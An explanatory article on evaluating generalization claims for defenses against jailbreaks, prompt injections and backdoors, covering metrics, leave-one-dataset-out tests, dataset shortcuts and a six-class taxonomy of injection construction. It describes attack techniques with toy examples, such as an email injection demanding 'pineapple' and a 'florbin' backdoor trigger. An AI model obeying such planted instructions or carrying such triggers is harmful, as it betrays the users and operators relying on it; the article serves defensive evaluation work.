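# How to Read Generalization Claims in AI Security Papers

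## What it means for a defense to generalize

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to text. Chatbots run on LLMs, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model read email, search the web or run code for a user. These systems all take in text from people the developer does not control, some of whom try to make the system misbehave. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defenses against them.

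Papers often report that a defense generalizes, meaning that it also stops attacks that weren't used to build it. Operators care about this property most, because future attacks aren't in anyone's training data. But an "unseen" attack can be anything from an old attack with a few words changed to a technique nobody had thought of, and stopping a given percentage of attacks means very different things in the two cases.

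### Three attacks and who controls the input

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as direct prompting that aims to get around the restrictions on a model's output. For example, a shop's chatbot might be instructed to keep next week's discount secret. A customer asks for the discount and is refused, then asks again in a disguised form and gets it.

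An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the victim is often the user. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple", and the assistant does. NIST attributes this weakness to LLMs receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

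A backdoor attack starts earlier, in training. An attacker who can alter the training data or the model itself makes the model behave normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a film-review classifier might sort reviews correctly except that it rates every review containing the nonsense word "florbin" as positive. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

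What a good defense has to do depends on who controls the input. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse, because the request itself is harmful. An agent that encounters a prompt injection has to ignore the planted instruction and keep using the rest of the document, because stopping work would prevent the attack but also fail the user.

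### Kinds of defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defenses it tests into four groups. The easiest to add is extra instructions in the prompt, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks until it stops obeying them. A third option is a detector, a separate classifier that reads the input or the output and blocks what looks like an attack. The fourth group, hidden checks, relies on something the attacker presumably does not know. For example, the system might ask a model to repeat a secret word while it reads a document, and treat the document as suspect if the model does not repeat the word.

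In system design, defenders assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and they limit the damage it can do. NIST's examples include splitting work among several models with different permissions, and letting a model access untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. Against backdoors, defenders search a model's internals for signs of a planted behavior, watch incoming inputs for triggers, or retrain the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. Retraining can fail, and NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and through additional safety training.

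### What the numbers measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. It depends on the set of cases, how many attempts the attacker gets at each (the attack budget), and the grader, often another LLM, that decides whether an attack worked.

When a detector guards a model, an attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and also works on the model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the attack success rate (ASR) by the share of attacks that the detector misses. If attacks work 60% of the time on the bare model and the detector catches 90% of them, the result is 6%. If the detection rate is measured over all attacks, including those that fail on the bare model, this product is correct only when the detector misses working attacks as often as failing ones.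 If the 10% that the detector misses all work on the model, the true figure is 10%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so papers often report AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. A detector can have an excellent AUC and still be one that many operators would hesitate to install. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector for injections that lie dormant until some condition holds, and reports an AUC of 0.977. At the threshold it uses, the detector catches 88.0% of the attacks and flags 4.7% of harmless texts. If an assistant read a thousand harmless documents a day, the detector would raise 47 false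 alarms daily, and it would still miss about one attack in eight.

Papers differ in what they count, too. *BASIS* (2026), which presents another prompt injection detector, also computes a false positive rate over attacks that the model would have resisted on its own.

Benign utility is how well the defended system does its ordinary work when nobody attacks it. A low ASR is close to meaningless without this number. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, notes that a defense can make a model safe and useless by refusing everything. Even a serious defense can reduce benign utility sharply. In one experiment by He and colleagues, training a small Llama model on attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 40.21% to 15.46%.

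All these figures depend on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and can observe, and what resources the attacker has. In the threat model of He and colleagues, for example, the attacker can plant text in the documents and tool results that an agent reads, but can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defense without a threat model is often unfalsifiable because nobody can tell which attacks would count against it. They also argue that an attack outside the stated threat model may show that a defense has little practical use, but doesn't refute what the defenders claimed.

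### Two attackers called "adaptive"

Papers often describe their attacker as adaptive, but the word has two meanings. He and colleagues observe that in machine learning it usually refers to someone who knows how the defense works and designs the attack around it. Security researchers use it for someone who queries the target repeatedly and revises the attack after each result. He and colleagues propose calling the first kind of attacker defense-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive.

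Knowing the defense and revising after failed attempts are independent abilities. An attacker might study a published defense and then send a single message, or send five hundred without knowing that any defense exists. Recent papers use "adaptive" for either ability. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) defines adaptive attacks by knowledge of the defense. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) uses the word for revision after each failed attempt, and reports that a guard that stops nearly every fixed attack fails in about one in three episodes against an attacker who revises. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of attacks on LLM graders, distinguishes the two and leaves both for future work.

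Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design, an assumption called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They say a defender may keep a key or a random number secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, but should not count on hiding the method. Much published testing is weak by that standard. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, acknowledges using fixed attacks, so its results apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and colleagues call protection against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum".

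Some tests labeled adaptive are small in scale. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tested an injection detector with an adaptive attack that ran for 50 steps per example, using GCG, a program that searches for effective attack text with a model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as the usual length of a GCG run. Besides the label, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew and how many tries the attacker got.

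### Five things "generalizes" can mean

Suppose a company sells a detector that guards an email assistant against prompt injections, and advertises "98% of unseen attacks blocked". The developers trained it on 5,000 injections and tested it on 500 others, of which it blocked 490. Whether this result supports the claim depends on where the 500 test injections came from.

If the test attacks are new wordings of old attacks, the 98% shows that the detector has not simply memorized sentences, which is a useful but modest result. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* includes a careful test of this kind. The researchers split their injections into five kinds of component, trained on combinations of 70% of the pieces, and tested on combinations of the remaining 30%. They repeated this ten times, and the 88.0% detection rate comes from this test. The paper calls the test attacks "entirely unseen", which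 is true of their wording, but they all belong to one type of attack.

A test on new techniques is harder to pass. Suppose none of the 5,000 training examples contained an injection posing as a notice from the assistant's operator, but all 500 test examples did. A result of 98% would then be impressive, because wording is a poor guide to technique. As He and colleagues point out, two injections can share almost no words and still redirect an agent in the same way. Technique coverage, the share of known techniques in the test, matters more here than the number of test texts, and somebody has to decide where one technique ends and the next begins. *BASIS* trained the detector on one of six attack types at a time and tested it on the others, and it ranked attacks above harmless inputs perfectly every time. However, the types overlap, since one of them, "combined injection", is a blend of others.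 A perfect score also deserves some suspicion. When *Defusing Explosive Prompts* scored attack texts with no document around them, the AUC rose to 0.9999, and the paper warns that a value so close to 1.0 cannot distinguish real generalization from a shortcut.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a similar experiment on jailbreaks. After training on plainly worded harmful requests alone, the defense rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three families that included human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. Many jailbreaks still contain the harmful request in legible form, so the defense may be recognizing the request rather than the trick. If so, the result would carry over to new tricks that leave the request legible, but less surely to ones that obscure it.

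If the 500 came from a dataset that another group compiled, the 98% would suggest that the detector does not depend on the quirks of one collection, such as its formatting or most common topics. The techniques might still not be new to the detector, since two groups may well have gathered the same ones. *AlignSentinel* uses "generalizability" in this sense. The researchers trained on their own benchmark and tested on two external ones. They sampled 100 examples from one of these, OpenPromptInjection, and applied the five attacks that come with it.

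The brochure's claim might instead mean that the detector works whichever model runs the assistant. For a detector that reads only the text, this is trivially true. The comparison detectors in *BASIS* have identical scores on all six models because their scores don't depend on the model. Testing across models is informative for defenses that work inside the model or whose success is measured by its responses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selected combinations of defenses on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then applied three of the combinations to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They cut ASR by between 84.8% and 100%. Most of the harmful goals in this test were also new (13.5% overlapped with the earlier set), but the attacks were the paper's five representative methods. The result therefore supports the claim that the combinations work on other models, but gives little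 evidence about whether they work against other attack methods.

In the broadest sense, a defense generalizes if its protection carries over to new tasks or domains, as when the email assistant becomes a coding agent or the attacker pursues a different kind of goal. The defense in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) makes a model discount text according to where it came from. The researchers built and tested it on injections that switch the model to another task, then placed jailbreak prompts in the same untrusted channel. With the defense, none of these prompts succeeded on any of three models. Without it, they succeeded 41.04% of the time on Mistral-7B, one of the three. But in a real jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose request does not arrive through the untrusted channel, so a defense that acts on origin alone has no basis for discounting it.

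A new domain also brings new harmless inputs. Our invented detector might block 98% of attacks on a hospital's inbox by blocking much of the hospital's mail, including harmless messages. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose on ordinary reasoning problems, with no attack present, after defensive training that consisted largely of conflicting instructions and security topics.

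A defense that generalizes in one of these senses may not generalize in another. For example, a detector that relies on a quirk of one attack technique may work with many models but fail against a different technique.

### Average case and worst case

Ordinary machine learning has a settled notion of generalization. Researchers set aside some examples at random and train on the rest, and accuracy on the held-out examples estimates accuracy on future ones, provided the future comes from the same source. Cats do not change their appearance because cat classifiers have improved. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the quantity that training should make small as an expected loss:

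$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution from which such pairs come. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from $\mathcal{D}$. With an attacker present, the expression becomes

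$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows and $\delta$ is one such change. The maximum means that for every input the attacker picks the change that does the most damage. The parameters $\theta$ are already fixed when the attacker picks, which is how the formula expresses that the attacker moves after the defender.

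Researchers can estimate the plain average by drawing a few hundred examples. They can't estimate the maximum this way, because the worst input may be one that random draws would almost never hit. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but somebody who searches for one may find it. If the grading is right, a test against real attacks therefore gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do.

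The brochure's 98% shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose there are 100 techniques, equally common in the test set, and the detector always blocks 98 of them and never blocks the other two. The 98% is then accurate, but an attacker who tries the techniques one by one will always get in by the 99th attempt.

For language models it is natural to replace the loss with plain success or failure:

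$$\text{worst-case ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a, x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the test cases, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and $s(a, x_i)$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The maximum sits inside the sum, and Carlini and colleagues accordingly recommend comparing attacks case by case. If three attacks each succeed on 10% of the cases, and on different ones, a paper that reports its best single attack will print 10%. An attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 30%.

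How well a defense works depends on the attacker's strength, even when the defense was built to withstand the strongest attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier against the strongest attack they had. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the classifier got 64% of images right when attackers had no access to the network and 46% when they had full access.

In that work, $\mathcal{S}$ was at least small and precisely defined, since the attacker could change each pixel only slightly. Rando and colleagues point out that research on language models almost always leaves the attacker's inputs unbounded, because any text might be a successful attack. They add that these models train on so much of the internet that clean held-out test sets hardly exist any more.

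Testing a defense on held-out wordings, techniques, datasets, models or domains replaces one fixed distribution with another, so the result is still an average. That average may be the right measure if attackers only copy prompts they found online, and Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. But it can be very wrong when attackers adapt to the defense. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of twelve published defenses, the majority of which had originally reported rates near zero.

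## Test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data

The easiest way to test a detector on new attacks is to hold back part of the training collection. Researchers pool several public datasets, shuffle the examples, train on 80% of them and test on the other 20%. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the pool into five parts and use each part once as the test set. Barring duplicates, no test example is in the training set, but every test example comes from a dataset that the detector was trained on. The detector may be able to get the answer right just by recognizing the dataset.

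Suppose the makers of our email detector have 1,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password, and 1,000 harmless emails from a company archive. They hold back 200 of each for testing. Nearly all the emails open with a greeting and hardly any of the attacks do, so training might produce a detector that flags every text without a greeting. If 196 of the 200 test emails and 2 of the 200 test attacks open with a greeting, the detector catches 198 attacks, raises 4 false alarms and is right 98.5% of the time.

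When a customer installs the detector, it misses an injection hidden in an email because there is a greeting above the injection, and it blocks a calendar entry because the entry has no greeting. Ten times as many examples from the same two sources would not have exposed the problem, because the score would still have been about 98.5%.

The greeting is a dataset shortcut, a feature that reveals which dataset an example came from, so a classifier can use it to predict the label without detecting an attack. Shortcuts are easiest to find when all the examples in a dataset have the same label. Datasets that contain both attacks and harmless examples can have similar shortcuts, for instance if one person wrote all the attacks in one style and copied the harmless examples from elsewhere.

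In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text). Each probe was trained on one all-malicious and one all-harmless dataset, and accuracy on a random 20% test split exceeded 98%. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on its split but caught only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench, two collections it had not trained on. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the same-source tests, so those counts alone are enough for a high score on most of them. Wang and colleagues also had a model rewrite harmful requests to keep the sentence structure but make the content innocent, such as changing a question about bombs to one about bread. The probes still flagged between 63%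 and 92% of the rewrites.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A pool of two datasets is an extreme case. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests whether shortcuts matter less in a large and varied pool, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, and the harmless examples are mostly business emails and ordinary prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and compares the resulting detector with other companies' products, so Fomin has a commercial interest in the results. However, the datasets are public, and Fomin released the code.

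The detectors are linear probes. Fomin ran each text through a language model, recorded the activations of one layer at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression. This gives every activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. The test is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), and it adapts a procedure from research on how classifiers cope with new domains:

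1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score every example in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.
5. Pool all the scores and compute the AUC.

Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar larger one, which left 17 rounds. The pooling is necessary because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, and computing an AUC requires both.

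On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. This means it ranked a random harmless text above a random attack about 4 times in 1,000 under cross-validation and 88 times in 1,000 under LODO. Across four models from three families, the gap ranged from 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B).

Pooling may account for some of this. In LODO each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and a probe can rank the examples within a dataset well while scoring all of them too high or too low. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. These differences lower the pooled AUC, but they are also a real problem for an operator, who has to choose a threshold before seeing the new data.

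Six datasets come with official test sets, which allows a comparison for each of them. The figures below are accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Same-source test | LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% attacks | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | password game, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | business email, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
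| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, and Deepset's test set has only 116 examples, so small differences mean little. All of the Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training, which should worry anyone who wants to guard an email assistant. A likely reason is that most of the remaining training emails came from two injection datasets in which nearly every example was an attack.

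Four of these six datasets contain both malicious and harmless examples, so datasets with only one kind cannot be the whole explanation. Results also depended heavily on the model. InjecAgent is a dataset of injections placed in tool responses. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks without having trained on any of them, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

### Which features depend on a single dataset

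To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and asked how much each one's coefficient changed when a dataset was missing from training. The measure is called coefficient retention:

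$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient after training without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0, which drops to 0.06 without Jayavibhav but stays near 1.9 when any other dataset is left out. Retention uses the minimum, so it is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03. Fomin found a feature that kept only 3% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was left out. A value near 1 means that the coefficient doesn't depend much on any single dataset. A negative value means that leaving out one of the datasets turns a feature from evidence of an attack into evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

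Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on each model, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is a judgment call, and on Llama the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about equally often on attacks and harmless texts. The other six were active much more often on attacks, so Fomin would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack if frequency had been the only test.

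Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO, and one result counts against that explanation. Deleting all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information about a text's origin. A separate classifier using the features was 96.6% accurate at identifying which of the 18 datasets a text came from, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

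Fomin also tried seven standard remedies:

- Adversarial training, which penalizes a network if a second classifier can tell the datasets apart from its internal representation, raised the overall LODO result by 0.4 points but was unstable from run to run.
- Giving small datasets more weight in training lowered the result by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula.
- Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
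- Balancing attacks against harmless examples made practically no difference.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.
- Erasing the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets lowered it by 1.75 points.

Erasing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one email injection dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Erasing random directions changed almost nothing, so the 16 must have carried information that the probe needed. InjecAgent is the only dataset in the pool whose attacks sit in tool responses, so a feature that identifies the dataset probably also helps to identify that kind of attack. If so, removing everything specific to a dataset also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

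### How rankings change on other datasets

If all detectors lost the same amount of performance on new datasets, same-source tests would still identify the best one. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The IBM researchers trained four of these themselves, including three fine-tuned language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2). The fourth was a random forest, a simple classifier that here used only the individual words in a prompt.

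They trained these four on 18 datasets, holding back 20% of each for testing, and kept nine other datasets out of training altogether. Five of the nine contain ordinary questions and instructions. The attacks came from the other four: ChatGPT DAN and Jailbreakchat (collections of jailbreaks from the web), MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) and ToxicChat (real conversations with a chatbot).

| Detector | AUC, same sources | AUC, new datasets | Attacks caught, same sources | Attacks caught, new datasets |
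|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.951 | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| LangKit injection detection | 0.863 | 0.954 | 40.6% | 65.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.569 | 0.772 | 21.7% | 55.1% |

DeBERTa stayed first by AUC. BERT fell from a tie for second place to fifth, behind even the random forest, while LangKit's detector rose from fifth to third. LangKit and Protect AI built their detectors on their own data, so the "new" datasets were not held out from them in a controlled way. LangKit's detector compares each prompt with known jailbreaks, which may well include some of the DAN prompts, but LangKit does not disclose which ones it uses. The improvement of these two detectors suggests that the new attacks were easier for some detectors, which makes the losses of the other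 four more striking.

The new datasets contained only 376 attacks, so the difference between GPT-2 and BERT in the last column is about three prompts. In Zizzo and colleagues' results, F1 (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) falls sharply for all four of their own detectors. But F1 scores on the two test sets are not comparable, because attacks made up 16% of the first set and 3.5% of the second. DeBERTa's false positive rate is a better guide. Calculated from the published figures, it is about 0.4% on familiar sources and 2.9% on new ones.

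Zizzo and colleagues offer two readings of their results. Public datasets may represent the variety of jailbreaks well, in which case small classifiers are good enough and much cheaper than LLM guardrails. Or LLM guardrails may generalize better, but nobody has data rich enough to show it. Public collections overlap, which makes the first reading hard to accept on this evidence. One of the training datasets contains jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and websites, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that some of its prompts resemble ones from Jailbreakchat, which Zizzo and colleagues held out. They removed duplicates across datasets, but edited copies could have remained.

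Most operators choose among finished detectors and can't retrain them with a dataset left out. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, studied this situation with 15 released prompt injection detectors. Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless inputs, then measured how many injections it caught on several benchmarks. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, where it caught 95.1% of injections. It caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, which simulates an agent that uses tools. The detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks had a Kendall's τ of 0.01, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

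PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, explains its 95.1% score on BIPIA. The data contains none of the attack texts in BIPIA's official test half, so the score counts as a result on unseen attacks under the benchmark's rules. However, the training and test attacks came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document.

Another comparison suggests that the form of the input matters more than the attack text. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short stand-alone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in the output of a shopping tool, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the texts whose instruction was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best on both of Liu's agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside tool responses and documents. An audit of five of its training sources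 found no text from the benchmarks. False alarms were more predictable, since a detector that often flagged harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other (τ = 0.67).

### Near-duplicates

A random split also leaks when a dataset contains near-duplicates. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks in which the prompts share the same request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A random split of such a set puts nearly identical prompts in both the training and test data. In *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of their company's own detector, Goehausen and Sousa check for this with a second cross-validation that keeps each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split. However, their headline scores come from a split that ignores the groups.

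LODO prevents overlap between training and test data within a dataset but not across datasets, since a copy of a held-out prompt may remain in training as part of another dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them harmless prompts. He expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between ordinary test scores and LODO scores.

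Searches for exact copies miss paraphrases. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, looked for both. AdvBench shared few 13-word sequences with the other attack collections, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in them, as did about 10% of HarmBench's. Narendra excluded both datasets. Fomin's pool includes both, and another test there hints at the effect of such paraphrases. The probe recognized 71.1% of the two datasets' requests when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, but only 44.6% when all harmful requests were left out.

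Narendra's own test holds out one attack dataset and one harmless dataset in each round, so both kinds of test text are unfamiliar to the detector. With attacks and harmless texts weighted equally, the probes averaged 77% to 84% on direct attacks and 91% to 92% on indirect ones.

Overlap does not always inflate a score by much. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on a dataset that partly shares its source with the training data. Scores fell by only 2 to 3 points on 412 test prompts chosen for low overlap and unfamiliar attack strategies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the test prompts in one benchmark overlapped with its training data. Removing the 199 exact matches changed the F1 score from 0.8229 to 0.8230, although looser matches remained.

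### Labels, techniques and attackers

A detector may get a low LODO score simply because whoever compiled the left-out dataset had a different idea of what counts as an attack. Goehausen and Sousa check for prompts that appear in several public datasets under conflicting labels, which no detector can classify correctly in every dataset. In Fomin's comparison, Protect AI's detector caught every attempt to extract a password and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plainly worded harmful requests. Protect AI built it to find prompt injections, which those requests don't contain, so the 0% reflects a difference in definitions. The fall from 71.1% to 44.6% may have a similar cause, since without AdvBench and HarmBench the training data had few examples of plainly worded harmful requests labeled malicious.

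A high LODO score is ambiguous too, because a new dataset may not contain new techniques. The probe's score on SafeGuard fell just 1.2 points when Fomin left that dataset out of training. The probe may have learned something general, or the other datasets may have already covered SafeGuard's techniques. Distinguishing these explanations requires holding out techniques as well as datasets. Fomin acknowledges that LODO understates the loss in deployment when the datasets share a methodology.

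LODO also involves no adversary, since the attacks in the left-out dataset are fixed. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

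## Unseen attack techniques versus reworded attacks

Holding out a technique is harder than holding out a dataset, because researchers first have to decide when two attacks use the same technique.

Suppose three strangers each send our email assistant an injection. The first message poses as a notice from the assistant's operator and asks for the word "pineapple" at the end of the summary. The second also poses as an operator notice, but it is worded quite differently and asks the assistant to move a meeting. The third asks for "pineapple" again and repeats much of the first message's vocabulary, but presents the request as a move in a game. Although a program that compares wording would pair the first message with the third, a defender should pair it with the second, because a detector that has learned to flag operator notices will probably catch both of those and may well miss the third.

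### Why distances between texts mislead

The simplest measures of difference count the words or short phrases that two texts share. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. He and colleagues point out that because both kinds compare whole texts, details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the result. A single distance also can't show that one injection combines two techniques while another uses only one of them.

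Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, tested how well embedding clusters match attack techniques. They labeled 4,663 attack templates (injections with the specific request removed) from thirteen benchmarks with the techniques each one uses, then clustered the templates' embeddings without using the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement between clusters and techniques and 1 is a perfect match, clusters from an ordinary embedding scored 0.36. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40, so a template's source was a better guide to its techniques than its embedding was.

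Instructing the embedding model to represent how an attack is built rather than what it asks for raised the score to 0.51. Even then, two templates from different benchmarks with exactly the same techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time. Random pairs did so 15% of the time, partly because many random pairs come from the same benchmark. Each benchmark has its own phrasing, and the embeddings reflect it, much as our invented detector relied on greetings.

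Distances between texts are also easy to game. RL-Hammer is a language model that learns to write injections, and its developers tried rewarding it for writing texts that were far apart. It earned the reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text while repeating the same attack, according to He and colleagues.

### Six parts an attacker can change

The alternative is to classify attacks by how they work. Damianakis and Psounis propose a taxonomy of prompt injections called PIAtlas. They separate the request (what the attacker wants done) and the delivery (the email, web page or file that carries the text) from the construction, and classify only the construction. In their simplified picture, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, and each decision depends on a different part of the text. A class contains the techniques that change one of these parts while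 the request stays the same:

- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by declaring earlier instructions void.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source by imitating the formatting that a system uses for its own messages.
- Obfuscation makes the text harder for a filter to recognize while the model can still read it, for example by using another language.
- Social engineering adds a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
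- Scenario framing changes the situation in which the model judges the request, for example to a story or a game.
- Output coercion restricts the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

The two notices from the operator are social engineering if they make the claim in ordinary prose, and the game is scenario framing. All three messages also count as instruction manipulation because each contains a plain instruction. Such overlap is normal, as the median template in the study combines two classes and three techniques.

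The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. They checked for gaps by sorting 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. But they did the sorting themselves, and almost any attack would fit into classes this broad. The result is better evidence that the six classes cover known attacks than that the boundaries between them are right.

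An LLM assigned the labels. One of the two researchers also labeled 300 examples without seeing the LLM's labels, and the two sets agreed closely (F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques). This shows that an inventor of the labeling scheme and a well-instructed model apply it similarly, though outsiders might not.

The table gives the percentage of templates in each collection that use each class. The last row covers a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people tried to get injections past the defenses of a simulated email assistant.

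| Collection | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
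| LLMail-Inject | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

If a class counts only when at least 5% of templates use it, the four agent benchmarks (the first four rows) cover two to four of the six classes. None contains scenario framing. Larger collections don't necessarily cover more classes. ASB's 2,000 templates cover two, while a collection of 20 from an early paper on indirect injection covers all six. The external test of *AlignSentinel* described earlier took its five attacks from Open-Prompt-Injection, which covers only two classes.

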